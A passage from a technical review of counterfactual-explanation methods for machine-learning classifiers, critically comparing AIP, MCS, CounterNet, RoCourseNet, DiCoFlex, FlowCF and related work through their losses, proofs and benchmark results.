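It then multiplies the step sizes μ and γ by a factor β below 1. For faces, μ starts at 2, γ starts at 3, β is 0.9, and the search runs for at most 500 steps. After 44 steps, the step sizes have fallen below 1% of their starting values, so a search that has not reached the new class by then is unlikely to do so.

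The printed procedure mistakenly repeats the update while the classifier's answer is unchanged "or" the step limit has not been reached. As written, a search that never succeeded would run forever, and one that succeeded at step 10 would continue to the limit. Yang and colleagues evidently meant "and", since the procedure's last lines handle searches that ran out of steps.

With "and", the search ends at the first step that changes the classifier's prediction. The result lies just past the decision boundary on one path, and a closer counterfactual may exist elsewhere. If the search fails, the procedure reports that no valid counterfactual exists, although there may be one that this search did not find.

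### Reviews and faces

Yang and colleagues tested AIP on 500 queries from each of three datasets: Yelp reviews averaging 9 words, Amazon reviews averaging 15 words, and CelebA face images. The two review classifiers distinguished positive from negative reviews with accuracies of 89.58% and 88.16%. A VAE encoded each review, with sentiment as the only attribute. The face classifier distinguished male from female faces with an accuracy of 95.67%, and AttGAN supplied 13 editable attributes.

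The comparison included adversarial attacks and xGEMs, a method that searches a latent space without attributes. The attack TextBugger changed the review classifiers' answers most often, though AIP was competitive. On faces, the attack FGSM succeeded with nearly every query and AIP came second. The attacks were also faster than AIP, which took about as long as xGEMs on reviews and somewhat longer on faces. A version of AIP that updated its numbers at random rarely changed the review classifiers' answers, so AIP's success on reviews depended on the gradient.

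AIP did best on the share of latent numbers that differ between the query and the counterfactual. But this measure covers only changes in z, as computed by AIP's own encoder, so it leaves out whatever AIP changed through the attributes, whereas xGEMs has no attributes to change. The measure also counts every difference, however small. Gradient descent tends to change every number a little, so the result depends on the threshold below which a difference counts as zero, which Yang and colleagues do not give.

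A Yelp reviewer called a shop "the worst walmart neighborhood market out of any of them". AIP changed this to "the best walmart neighborhood market for all of them", which is fluent and clearly positive. It did less well with an Amazon review saying that an item worked as expected, which became "this item works bad just as i thought it would not play". DeepWordBug, another attack, changed the classifier's prediction for the Yelp review by misspelling a few words, including "worst" as "wosrt".

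Yang and colleagues think such misspellings offer little insight, and AIP's sentence is easier to understand. But a developer may find the misspelling more useful. Anyone would expect a sentiment classifier to treat "worst" and "best" differently, but its dependence on correct spelling is a weakness that the developer might not have known about.

The face experiment has a similar problem. The classifier predicts "Male", which is also one of the 13 attributes that AIP can edit. The search can therefore change the prediction just by making the face look male, without revealing whether the classifier also relies on short hair or the absence of make-up. Liu and colleagues had ruled out such trivial edits by holding the young/old attribute fixed.

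In another example, AIP edited a face that an age classifier had labelled old. Apart from "Young", the attributes that changed most were "Male", "Bushy_Eyebrows", "Black_Hair" and "Bangs". Yang and colleagues conclude that the classifier may have a gender bias. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is based on one face on which several attributes changed together. A stronger test would change only "Male" on many faces and record how often the predicted age changed.

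Yang and colleagues also used counterfactuals as extra training data. Adding 2,000 of them to 20,000 ordinary examples raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from information in reviews and photographs outside the 20,000, because the models that generated the counterfactuals had probably been trained on the full datasets.

### One generator for every query

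The second paper, which Yang and colleagues wrote with a researcher at J.P. Morgan, replaces AIP's search with amortised generation. It was an early example of this approach, but Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, had already trained a VAE whose decoder outputs a counterfactual instead of a copy of the query.

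The Model-based Counterfactual Synthesizer (MCS) uses a conditional GAN, in which both the generator and the discriminator receive extra information, in this case the query q. The generator G takes q and some random noise and outputs a table row r. Its training loss has three parts:

log(1 − D(r, q)) + cross-entropy(f(r), y′) + distance(r, q)

D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that r is a real row, so the first term falls as r becomes more realistic. The other two terms serve the same purpose as in AIP's loss, with f as the target classifier and y′ as the desired class. After training, each new draw of noise gives another counterfactual for the same person.

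Yang and colleagues used two real datasets. Adult covers 48,842 people and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Home Credit covers 344,971 loan applicants and has 39 columns. They timed the methods on 10, 20 and 30 queries, with a small neural network as the target classifier. MCS was much faster than four search methods, and its time per query stayed almost constant.

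MCS's counterfactuals generally lay farther from the query than those of DiCE, CADEX and another method that searches the table's features directly, and the gap was larger on the larger datasets. They did not generally lie farther away than those of C-CHVAE, which searches a VAE's latent space. Yang and colleagues explain that MCS learns the distribution of possible counterfactuals rather than searching for the nearest one. A loan applicant would therefore get advice quickly, but would usually have to change more than necessary to follow it.

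Yang and colleagues gave little evidence of validity. For two synthetic datasets with two features each, they plotted five random counterfactuals of one query, and all five had the desired class under each of three classifiers. They did not report a success rate for Adult or Home Credit.

To test how realistic the synthetic rows were, they trained new classifiers on those rows and compared their F-scores with those of classifiers trained on real rows. The F-score combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds.

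| Training data | Adult: random forest | Adult: neural network | Home Credit: random forest | Home Credit: neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rows | 0.616 | 0.435 | 0.602 | 0.386 |
| Rows from table-GAN, an earlier generator | 0.593 | 0.429 | 0.421 | 0.307 |
| Rows from MCS | 0.586 | 0.431 | 0.418 | 0.306 |

Scores fell little on Adult. On Home Credit, the random forest's score fell by about 30%, so the synthetic rows were missing much of what relates the 39 columns to loan repayment. Table-GAN did no better, which suggests that wide tables are hard to synthesize in general. Yang and colleagues left the query blank and removed the counterfactual loss for this test, so the scores measure the underlying generator and only indirectly its explanations.

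### What if the classifier is a random forest?

The generator learns from the gradient of its loss, whose second term includes the target classifier. A random forest, unlike a neural network, doesn't provide a useful gradient for that term. A forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, and each tree compares features with fixed thresholds. If a tree approves incomes of at least 1.5, raising an income from 1.0 to 1.1 doesn't change the tree's output. The forest's gradient is therefore zero except at the thresholds, where it is undefined.

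Yang and colleagues trained MCS with a random forest as the target classifier and found that the generator's loss fell more slowly than with a neural network or a support vector machine. They attribute this to the forest's less smooth decision boundary. But for a forest, the exact gradient of the classification term contains no information, so the other two terms would only train the generator to produce realistic rows near the query, whatever the forest predicts for them. The plotted counterfactuals for the forest did have the desired class, so the implementation may have included a workaround, but Yang and colleagues do not describe one.

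Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, identified this limitation in earlier generators and worked around it. Their generator proposes a counterfactual, the forest classifies it, and the reward is 1 if the prediction is the desired one and 0 otherwise. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward from the query and the proposal. Because the critic is a neural network, the generator can follow its gradient towards proposals with a higher predicted reward. Further loss terms penalise changes to the query and favour realistic rows.

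This approach needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works with any classifier. *ReLAX* (2021) also uses reinforcement learning to explain any model of tabular data, and *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) continues this line of work.

### Learning from rare values

A generator needs enough training examples of each kind of query. About 3% of the people in the Adult dataset are widowed, so a training batch of 500 rows contains about 15 of them. When Yang and colleagues used a generator trained in the usual way to produce records of widowed people, the records had the wrong distribution. Simply training it on more widowed people would make it overestimate how common they are.

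Their solution is umbrella sampling, a technique from molecular simulation. It draws from several deliberately biased versions of the data, then weights the results to undo the bias. Suppose one version is the original data, so 100 rows from it include 3 widowed people on average. A second version keeps every widowed person but only 3 in 97 of the others, so 100 rows from it include 50. The 200 rows together include 53 widowed people instead of the expected 6. Each row then gets the weight

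1 / (u₁/w₁ + u₂/w₂)

where uᵢ is the chance that version i keeps such a row, and wᵢ is the share of all rows that it keeps. The first version keeps everything, so u₁ and w₁ are both 1. The second keeps 6% of the data, so w₂ is 0.06. A widowed person gets a weight of about 0.057 and anyone else about 0.66. The 53 widowed people then count as 3 and the other 147 as 97, which restores the original proportions, but the generator has learned from many more widowed people.

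With many overlapping versions, the shares wᵢ are harder to calculate directly. Yang and colleagues collect them in a vector w and solve w = wM, where the matrix M describes how much the versions overlap and also depends on w. They used 8 versions for Adult and 32 for Home Credit. With these, the generator could produce the requested distributions for widowed people and for loan applicants living in office apartments, who make up about 1% of Home Credit. More versions improved the match but slowed training.

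For a single column, the frequencies are already known, and ordinary oversampling with corrective weights would have the same effect. The more complex procedure is mainly useful when rarity depends on continuous features or on several features together.

### Does education cause age?

Yang and colleagues also wanted counterfactuals in which related features change together. In their example, DiCE suggested a doctorate for a 22-year-old with a high-school education, with no change in age. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), which introduced DiCE, had already found that over a third of its counterfactuals that changed education were infeasible, most of them because they added a degree without increasing age. That paper filtered out the infeasible ones after the search.

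MCS builds the causal relationships between features into the generator. Each feature has its own small network, which receives noise and the values of the features that cause that feature. For the Adult dataset, Yang and colleagues assume "education → age", so one network outputs an education level and the next uses that level to output an age.

It is doubtful that education causes age. Studying takes time, but the degree itself doesn't make anyone older. In a survey of people at a single moment, age is more likely to influence education, since teenagers have not had time to earn a master's degree. Mahajan and colleagues had justified the causal arrow from education to age by arguing that a higher education level takes years to complete and "thus causes age to increase". This is a sensible rule about how one person can change, and checking it requires comparing the counterfactual with the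 query.

The wiring in MCS makes age depend on education across the whole population, but it doesn't make this comparison. Suppose people with master's degrees are typically 45. For a 55-year-old with a high-school education, the generator could output a master's degree and an age of 45 without breaking the assumed causal structure, and only the distance term discourages this.

*FCx* (2026) more appropriately states the rule as a constraint on changes. If education rises, age must rise, and if education stays the same, age must not fall. Mahajan and colleagues also use a loss term that penalises any fall in age. Limits on single features are not enough to enforce the rule. In an example from Samoilescu and colleagues, the user allowed an age between 40 and 45 and an education up to a master's degree. The generator gave a 40-year-old a master's degree but left his age at 40.

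To test the causal link they had built into their generator, Yang and colleagues used two statistical methods that estimate which of two variables causes the other. Both found stronger signs of "education → age" in the synthetic data than in the real data. The generator had therefore learned the assumed direction, but this is no evidence that the assumption is true, and the weaker signal in the real data is, if anything, a reason to doubt it.

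They also offer a proof that the causal direction can always be identified from the generated data. In general it can't. If B is a linear function of A plus bell-shaped noise, a reversed equation, with B as the cause, can produce exactly the same data. The proof therefore relies on an earlier result for cases where the effect is a non-linear function of the cause plus a separate noise term. To apply that result, it claims that a network receiving A and the noise Z side by side can be split into a sum:

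F(A, Z) = F₁(A) + F₂(Z)

This holds for linear functions, but the proof needs it to hold for a non-linear one. A single standard network unit, max(0, A + Z), is a counterexample. Raising Z from −1 to 1 raises the output by 2 when A is 1, but doesn't change it when A is −1. If the output were a sum of separate terms for A and Z, the effect of Z would not depend on A. The guarantee therefore fails for the generator as they describe it. Adding the noise after the non-linear part, as in B = F(A) + Z, would give the required form.

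### Table generators since 2021

Amortised generation became common enough that the survey *Efficient XAI Techniques* (2023) treated it as a separate category, divided into GAN-based and reinforcement-learning methods. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) describes the computation needed for search as the bottleneck in counterfactual generation. Other researchers have replaced the GAN with newer generative models, such as the diffusion model in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025).

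In *DiCoFlex*, Furman, Marszalek and colleagues (2025) avoid the gradient problem by learning from examples. For each training row, they find the nearest rows that the classifier assigns to the other class. They then train a normalising flow to make those neighbours probable given the original row. A normalising flow is a reversible network that can calculate the exact probability of any output. The classifier only has to label the data in advance, so the method can explain a random forest as easily as a neural network.

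A user can also ask DiCoFlex for fewer changes. For this option, training uses neighbours that are close under a distance that raises each feature's difference to the power p = 0.01 and adds up the results. A difference of 0.1 becomes 0.98 and a difference of 2 becomes 1.01, so the sum is close to the number of features that differ.

DiCoFlex took 0.12 seconds to explain 100 rows, while DiCE and two other search methods took more than 1,000 seconds on average. But it treats the user's restrictions as preferences and can violate them. When the user restricted changes to age, it still changed age noticeably in 6.9% of counterfactuals, compared with 83.3% without the restriction.

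*FlowCF*, from October 2026, can keep features exactly unchanged. Its first network uses flow matching to learn how to move a row towards nearby rows of the desired class. A second network, the gate, then learns which of these changes are unnecessary. Finally, the first network trains again with the gate fixed, to shorten the changes that remain. The counterfactual is

x′ = (1 − g) · x + g · F(x)

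where F(x) is the row that the first network proposes and g is 0 or 1 for each feature. In the toy bank, which approves an application when 2 × income + savings is at least 4, the first network might move an applicant from (1, 1) to (1.6, 1.3). If the gate blocks the change in savings, the result is (1.6, 1), which still scores 4.2. The last stage could then bring income down towards 1.5. FlowCF needs no gradients from the classifier itself, because it trains against a neural network that imitates the classifier's predictions.

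The next table shows FlowCF's averages over six datasets, with a neural network as the target classifier. The distance is in standard deviations and covers only numerical features. The average for categorical features covers the four datasets that have such features.

| Method | Generation | Validity | Numerical features changed | Numerical distance | Categorical features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
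| Wachter | search | 86.3% | 100% | 1.113 | not applicable |
| DiCE | search | 100% | 89.3% | 0.957 | 14.5% |
| REVISE | search | 71.7% | 99.0% | 0.819 | 17.2% |
| C-CHVAE | search | 90.0% | 100% | 0.763 | 19.6% |
| TABCF | search | 92.6% | 89.8% | 1.164 | 45.8% |
| DiCoFlex | amortised | 100% | 95.3% | 0.824 | 41.1% |
| FlowCF | amortised | 93.9% | 28.7% | 0.226 | 39.4% |

Amortised generation no longer has to move numerical features far, as it did with MCS. On Adult, FlowCF moved them by only 0.048 on average, compared with 2.643 for DiCE. But FlowCF changed almost half of the eight categorical features, while DiCE changed hardly any. Which method made the smaller change overall depends on how one compares a new occupation with a few more working hours. FlowCF's validity also fell to 84.1% on a dataset of credit-card defaults. DiCoFlex had perfect validity, but its test drew up to 100 candidates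 per query and kept only the successful ones.

*CounterFlowNet* (2026) objects that generative methods need pairs of originals and counterfactuals, which usually have to come from nearest neighbours. The objection applies to DiCoFlex and FlowCF, but not to MCS, which learns from the classifier's gradient. CounterFlowNet (unrelated to the image method CounterFlow) builds a counterfactual step by step, choosing a feature and then a new value for it. It learns to produce each counterfactual with a probability proportional to its overall quality, so one trained model can offer several explanations of the same prediction.

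These comparisons don't show how MCS would perform today, because neither FlowCF nor DiCoFlex was compared with it. AIP's difficulty with trivial edits also appears in FlowCF's small test on faces, which has six editable properties: bangs, glasses, hair, youth, maleness and smile. To change the answer of a classifier that labels faces as male or female, FlowCF altered only maleness, which *FlowCF* calls the correct property. Other methods also darkened the hair or made the face look older, and both traits are associated with being male in this dataset. Those changes may have been unnecessary, or they may have pointed to shortcuts that the classifier had learned. Telling which would require changing hair and age separately while holding maleness fixed.

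## Can one network learn to predict and to explain itself at the same time?

Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both start with a classifier that has already been trained. CounterNet trains a classifier and a counterfactual generator together, so a bank could enter an application once and get both a decision and a counterfactual. Guo and colleagues, at Pennsylvania State University and the University of Oregon, first presented it at a 2021 workshop on algorithmic recourse. The January 2022 preprint and the 2023 paper at KDD, a data-mining conference, differ in ways that affect what the explanations mean.

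Guo and colleagues objected that post-hoc methods are slow because they solve a search problem for every query, which is hard to dispute. They also argued that these methods balance validity against proximity badly because they have no access to the decision boundary. This seems overstated, since a search that can run the classifier and compute its gradients can locate the boundary quite precisely. If CounterNet finds better counterfactuals, there must be a more specific reason.

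### Encoder, predictor and generator

CounterNet consists of three small networks: an encoder, a predictor and a generator. In the Adult dataset, each person has two numerical and six categorical features. Guo and colleagues scale the numerical features to run from 0 to 1 and turn each categorical feature into a group of columns, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0s elsewhere. This gives 29 numbers per person, which the encoder compresses to 10. The predictor turns those into 10 more numbers, its last hidden layer, and then into probabilities for the two classes. The generator receives both sets of 10 and expands them into the 29 numbers of a counterfactual.

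The generator receives the values from the predictor's last layer because they indicate how strongly the record points to each class, and so roughly how far it is from the boundary. These values add no information, since the predictor computes them from the encoder's output, which the generator also has, but they save the generator from having to learn that computation. When Guo and colleagues removed this input, validity on Adult fell from 100% to 97% and the average distance rose by about 30%.

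During training, a feedback loop sends each counterfactual back through the encoder and the predictor to see what prediction it gets. In use, CounterNet drops the loop and passes each record through the three networks once, so it doesn't check the counterfactual it outputs. A bank could check it with one more pass and withhold any counterfactual that failed.

### Three losses and two updates

For a training record x with true label y, let ŷ be the predicted probability of class 1, and let ŷ′ be the same probability for the counterfactual x′. Training averages three losses over the records:

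L₁ = (y − ŷ)²
L₂ = (ŷ − (1 − ŷ′))²
L₃ = (x − x′)²

L₁ rewards accurate predictions, L₂ rewards validity and L₃ rewards proximity. The total is λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃, and the preprint sets the weights to 1, 0.2 and 0.01.

L₂ is zero only when the two predictions add up to 1. If the predictor gives an applicant a 10% chance of repaying a loan, L₂ is smallest when the counterfactual gets 90%, even though 51% would be enough for approval. L₂ therefore favours counterfactuals well inside the other class, while L₃ pulls them back towards the query.

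Reducing the total in a single step made training unstable, so Guo and colleagues update the weights twice for every batch of 128 records, first to reduce L₁ and then to reduce the weighted sum of L₂ and L₃. According to the rule in the preprint, both updates change the weights of all three networks. Guo and colleagues also replace the labels 1 and 0 with random values near them, such as 0.9 and 0.1, to keep the predictor from becoming overconfident.

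The preprint includes a lemma to explain why a single step fails. It uses a slightly different validity loss, with the true label in place of ŷ, and lets the counterfactual approach the query, so that ŷ′ approaches ŷ. Let p be their common value and ∇p its gradient with respect to the weights. For a record with y = 1,

L₁ = (1 − p)², with gradient −2(1 − p)∇p
L₂ = p², with gradient 2p∇p

and the dot product of the two gradients is

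−4p(1 − p) · ‖∇p‖²

A record with y = 0 gives the same result. The product is negative whenever p is between 0 and 1, so a small gradient descent step on one loss increases the other. At p = 0.8, the product is −0.64 times the squared length of ∇p. The losses conflict because they require opposite predictions for what has become the same input.

The limit ignores the distance between a query and a valid counterfactual. When a classifier is confident about a query, its decision boundary is some way off, and its gradient there can be quite different. Suppose a classifier has one input and outputs 1/(1 + e^(−(wx + b))), with w = 1 and b = 0. Its prediction is 0.88 for a query at x = 2 and 0.12 for a counterfactual at x′ = −2, so CounterNet's own validity loss is zero. If the query's label is 1, increasing w raises the prediction at 2 and lowers it at −2, which reduces both of the lemma's losses.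 The gradients of those losses have opposite signs for b, but their dot product over both parameters is positive. The lemma therefore identifies a possible cause of unstable training, and only experiments can show whether it matters.

In the preprint's experiments, one network apparently did learn both. But with a single update per batch, the validity loss on the Adult dataset stayed high. Replacing the squared losses with cross-entropy, or using the original labels, made that loss fluctuate much more.

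### Results on six datasets

The preprint compares CounterNet with five post-hoc methods, which explained a separate classifier that had the same encoder and predictor design as CounterNet but was trained only for accuracy. Guo and colleagues left out the Model-based Counterfactual Synthesizer because its paper had reported results similar to those of C-CHVAE, which they included.

CounterNet's predictions were about as accurate as that classifier's. The difference was at most half a percentage point on four datasets, but CounterNet was 1.2 points better on Student and 1.4 points worse on Breast Cancer. The table compares its counterfactuals with those from Wachter and colleagues' method. HELOC concerns homeowners' applications for credit, OULAD concerns students dropping out of online courses, and Student concerns exam results. The last two columns give "second-order validity", which Guo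 and colleagues introduced. It is the share of counterfactuals that still work after every numerical change of 2 units or less is reversed.

| Dataset | CounterNet: validity | CounterNet: distance | Wachter: validity | Wachter: distance | CounterNet: second-order validity | Wachter: second-order validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 99.5% | 7.173 | 75.8% | 5.844 | 99.5% | 76.4% |
| HELOC | 98.8% | 4.389 | 100% | 5.403 | 98.8% | 100% |
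| OULAD | 99.5% | 11.923 | 100% | 12.842 | 98.0% | 100% |
| Student | 98.7% | 20.109 | 80.3% | 13.213 | 98.2% | 66.9% |
| Titanic | 100% | 14.654 | 91.0% | 16.493 | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| Breast Cancer | 100% | 3.977 | 100% | 4.052 | 93.7% | 69.9% |

CounterNet's main advantage is its consistent validity. Wachter and colleagues' method did worst on Adult, Student and Titanic, where most features are categorical. Its gradient search can move someone a third of the way from one occupation to another. Guo and colleagues then converted such results to whole categories, which may have undone many successful changes. In *CARLA*, an independent benchmark of 11 other methods, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) also found that the search succeeded for only 50% of people on Adult when the classifier was a neural network, but for 100% on a credit dataset.

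The distances are harder to interpret. On HELOC and OULAD, a method designed to find the nearest counterfactual always found a valid one, but its counterfactuals were farther away than CounterNet's. Either the search often stopped at a poor solution, or CounterNet's predictor, which is a different network, has a decision boundary closer to its queries. On Breast Cancer, ProtoCF, which steers its search towards typical examples of the desired class, also reached 100% validity, and its counterfactuals were about half as far away as CounterNet's.

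CounterNet's counterfactuals are not sparse. On average, they changed 5.4 of the eight features in Adult and all 30 in Breast Cancer. The losses contain no term for the number of changed features, and because they square the size of each change, they barely penalize tiny ones.

People can't act on advice to eat 0.523 grams less sugar a day, so second-order validity measures whether counterfactuals still work after such small changes are reversed. On Breast Cancer, reversing them cut ProtoCF's validity from 100% to 33% and DiCE's from 99% to 20%. Their counterfactuals depended on many small changes that together only just crossed the decision boundary, while most of CounterNet's were far enough past it to remain valid. But the test used a threshold of 2 for what counts as small, and a change of 2 means something different for years, working hours and cell measurements. On Breast Cancer, this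 threshold removed about 22 of CounterNet's 30 changes, so the results there depended partly on the units of measurement.

CounterNet took 0.64 milliseconds to explain one Adult record, and Wachter and colleagues' method took 1,432. For all 32,561 records, that is about 21 seconds against 13 hours. These times exclude training, which takes about three times as long for CounterNet as for the predictor alone. The gap is smaller with other generators, such as the VAE of Mahajan and colleagues, which took 1.7 milliseconds. Some searches are also fast. In the benchmark by Pawelczyk and colleagues, a simple random search called Growing Spheres found a valid counterfactual for everyone in Adult at about 10 milliseconds each.

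CounterNet did less well on images and on tables with more than two classes. On a dataset with seven types of forest, its counterfactuals always reached the desired type, but its predictions were 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the separate classifier's, and its counterfactuals were twice as far from the query as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, Guo and colleagues found that only 52.4% of its counterfactuals were valid, and they consider the current version of CounterNet unsuitable for images.

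### A doctorate and shorter hours

Guo and colleagues showed how an ordinary user might receive an explanation, using the example of a person from the Adult dataset who had finished high school and worked 48 hours a week. The predictor put this person's income at no more than $50,000 a year. CounterNet's counterfactual changed age, education and working hours. They dropped the change in age because it was smaller than 2 years and wrote the other changes as a sentence of advice to get a doctorate and work 33.5 hours a week.

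The sentence begins "If you want the ML model to predict that you will earn more", and the altered record does get the higher prediction. But the suggestion is poor career advice, because it ignores the years of study, as DiCE's suggestion of a doctorate for a 22-year-old does, and few people raise their income by working 14.5 hours less. Guo and colleagues list causality and how hard changes are to make in practice among the things CounterNet leaves out.

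The shorter hours may not be necessary for the prediction. Hours in Adult run from 1 to 99, so after scaling, a change of 14.5 hours adds only about 0.02 to the squared distance. Changing education adds 2, because one column goes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Keeping the distance small therefore does little to stop the generator from changing the hours. Restoring the 48 hours and running the predictor again would show whether the change is needed. If the prediction stayed high, the explanation should mention only the doctorate. If it fell, the predictor would have learned something odd about people with doctorates who work long hours, which a developer would want to know.

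Some unsuitable changes, such as a change of gender, are easy to rule out. In the conference version, Guo and colleagues restore the original values of such features after each generation step, in training and in use. This did not lower validity on any of three datasets and hardly changed the distances.

### From preprint to conference paper

The preprint's subtitle, "End-to-End Training of Counterfactual Aware Predictions", became "End-to-End Training of Prediction Aware Counterfactual Explanations" in the conference version, which matches a change in the method. The second update now changes only the generator's weights, not the encoder's or the predictor's, so the counterfactuals still depend on the predictions but no longer affect them.

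A new lemma explains the change. L₂ is lower when the predictor gives opposite answers to two inputs that L₃ pushes together, and the predictor can only do that by becoming steep. Steep classifiers are more vulnerable to adversarial examples because a small change to the input has a large effect on the output. Consistent with this, in an experiment on Adult, small adversarial perturbations changed the predictor's answers considerably more often than an ordinary classifier's when the second update could also change the predictor. There was almost no difference when the predictor was frozen during that update.

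The conference version also corrects the lemma about conflicting gradients by using the actual validity loss. As the counterfactual approaches the query, that loss becomes (2p − 1)², and the dot product is

8(p − y)(2p − 1) · ‖∇p‖²

This is negative only if the predictor already classifies the record correctly. For a record with y = 1, it is −0.96 times the squared length of ∇p at p = 0.8, but +2.24 times the squared length at p = 0.3. Minimising L₂ moves p towards 0.5, the only value at which p = 1 − p. If the record is misclassified, this also moves p towards the correct label.

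The reported results also changed. The conference version raises the weight of L₃ from 0.01 to 0.1 and divides distances by the number of encoded features. On Adult, the distance for Wachter and colleagues' method is the old figure divided by 29, or 0.202. The same division would give 0.247 for CounterNet, but the conference version reports 0.196, with 100% validity. CounterNet's counterfactuals on this dataset were therefore farther from the inputs than those of Wachter and colleagues' method in the preprint, but are slightly closer in the conference version. The second-order results are unchanged from the preprint.

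The conference version's appendix probably contains a copying error. For six methods, the distances and sparsity scores for the Student dataset match those for OULAD to three decimal places. The duplicated figures give CounterNet a distance of 0.075, the lowest of any method. Dividing the preprint's distances by Student's 85 encoded features gives 0.237 for CounterNet and 0.155 for Wachter and colleagues' method, so CounterNet's claimed lead on this dataset is doubtful.

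The conference version gives figures for its ablations, which the preprint showed only as learning curves. Credit is a dataset of credit-card defaults.

| Version of CounterNet | Adult: validity | Adult: distance | Credit: validity | Credit: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 0.196 | 100% | 0.132 |
| Generator trained after the predictor | 100% | 0.276 | 100% | 0.247 |
| No last layer passed to the generator | 97% | 0.256 | 99% | 0.339 |
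| No shared encoder | 96% | 0.257 | 99% | 0.265 |
| Cross-entropy instead of squared losses | 86% | 0.238 | 96% | 0.210 |
| One update per batch | 64% | 0.248 | 92% | 0.251 |

Every change made the counterfactuals worse. Guo and colleagues take the second row as evidence for joint training, since the distance is much larger when the generator is trained after the predictor is finished. But in the conference version the generator cannot influence the predictor, so the predictor should be much the same whether the generator is trained alongside it or afterwards. Any benefit must come from how the generator learns. A half-trained predictor is less confident and may provide more useful gradients than a finished one, or the two generators may have received different amounts of training. If either explanation is right, a better training schedule might give a post-hoc generator the same benefit.

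### Does joint training explain a model or change it?

Training the predictor on L₂, as the preprint's update rule does, rewards the predictor for being easy to explain. In an extreme case, the generator could add a small pattern that never occurs in real records, and the predictor could learn to reverse its answer whenever the pattern appears. The predictor would remain as accurate on real people, and every counterfactual would be valid and very close to the original record. Each counterfactual would correctly describe the predictor's behavior but reveal nothing about how it classifies real applicants.

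There is no evidence that CounterNet did this. But when the predictor was left unfrozen, the validity loss made it easier to flip, which is a milder effect of the same kind. Freezing the predictor prevents this, so the conference version's counterfactuals explain what is in effect an ordinary classifier. It is less clear whether the preprint's results came from a frozen predictor. CounterNet's accuracy on Adult, HELOC and OULAD is the same to three decimal places in both versions, which would be surprising if the update rule had really changed in between. Guo and colleagues may have carried the old figures over, or the preprint's code may already have frozen the predictor.

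Running Wachter and colleagues' search on both CounterNet's predictor and the separately trained classifier would directly test whether joint training moved the decision boundary. If the nearest counterfactuals were closer for CounterNet's predictor, it did. Neither version of the paper reports this comparison.

Guo and colleagues also address the concern that CounterNet can't explain a model somebody else has already trained. They say that, unlike post-hoc methods, it is meant for developers who have the training data and build the predictor and the explanations from scratch, for example to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation without losing accuracy. For an existing model, they suggest training CounterNet's predictor to imitate it. When they tried this, validity was 98% or 99% on four datasets, and the distances were close to the original ones. The paper does not specify whether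 they measured validity with the original model or its imitation, and only the original model's prediction would matter to an applicant.

This is a reasonable account of who should use CounterNet. A bank that designs its own model may legitimately prefer one whose refusals come with workable advice. An outside auditor, however, wants to know what the bank's model relies on, and the bank has an interest in explanations that look good.

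### Training for explanations that survive a new model

Banks retrain their models, and a counterfactual that worked on last year's model may fail on this year's. *RoCourseNet* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same group, trains CounterNet's generator to handle possible future models. During training, an algorithm shifts the training records slightly and retrains a copy of the predictor on them for a few steps. It then adjusts the shifts to make as many current counterfactuals as possible fail on the copy, and repeats the process. The generator learns to produce counterfactuals that still work on the resulting worst-case copy.

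The evaluation used real changes in data. The Loan dataset contains about 450,000 American business loans from 1994 to 2009, divided by year. German Credit has an original and a corrected edition, and Student covers two schools. Guo, Jia and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a model trained on one part of a dataset and tested them on models trained on the other parts. The table shows the share that still got the desired prediction. ROAR-LIME is an earlier method designed for the same problem.

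| Method | Loan | German Credit | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 88.5% | 77.2% | 67.3% |
| CounterNet | 63.9% | 70.6% | 85.9% |
| ROAR-LIME | 91.8% | 79.2% | 82.0% |
| RoCourseNet | 96.9% | 96.4% | 100% |

CounterNet did worst on Loan and German Credit, even though 96% of its counterfactuals on each had worked with the original model. High validity with the original model evidently doesn't ensure validity with a new one. RoCourseNet improved on Loan without making larger changes, but on German Credit, where it had only about a thousand records to train on, the average distance rose from 5.719 to 6.903.

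The improvement also occurs when the predictor and the generator are trained separately. When Guo, Jia and colleagues applied their procedure to a plain generator for an already trained classifier, the share of its counterfactuals that stayed valid after a change of model rose from 60.7% to 90.6%.

### Training the model without a generator

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, use counterfactuals to change the classifier itself. Their method has no built-in generator and places no restrictions on the network's design. During training, it runs an ordinary gradient search for counterfactuals of some of the training records. For each counterfactual x′, it draws a real example x⁺ of the desired class, and adds a penalty to the classifier's loss:

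s(x′) − s(x⁺)

Here s is the classifier's raw score for the desired class. The penalty trains the classifier to score real examples higher and the counterfactuals lower, so unrealistic inputs gradually stop producing the desired prediction. The two effects balance once the counterfactuals resemble real data. The method also saves inputs from early in each search, when they have barely changed, and trains the classifier to resist them as adversarial examples.

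This is nearly the reverse of the preprint's update rule, in which L₂ rewards a predictor for changing its answer on whatever the generator outputs. Altmeyer and colleagues penalise a classifier that changes its answer too easily. They also describe a method by Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani that goes further than CounterNet in the opposite direction from their own. It deliberately makes a classifier susceptible to small changes towards the favourable class, so that nearly everyone has some way to obtain it.

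Altmeyer and colleagues tested their method on nine datasets. On three of the four tables of real data, the counterfactuals were about 10% closer to real examples of the desired class, while on Adult the distance stayed almost the same. The classifiers also withstood adversarial attacks much better, usually with little loss of ordinary accuracy. But validity fell from 99% to 68% on Adult and from 100% to 72% on a dataset of credit-card defaults. They don't consider this a defect, since the method is meant to remove unrealistic counterfactuals that require only small changes, and a longer search can find more valid ones. That is fair as far as the classifier is concerned, but an applicant for whom the search fails still gets no explanation.

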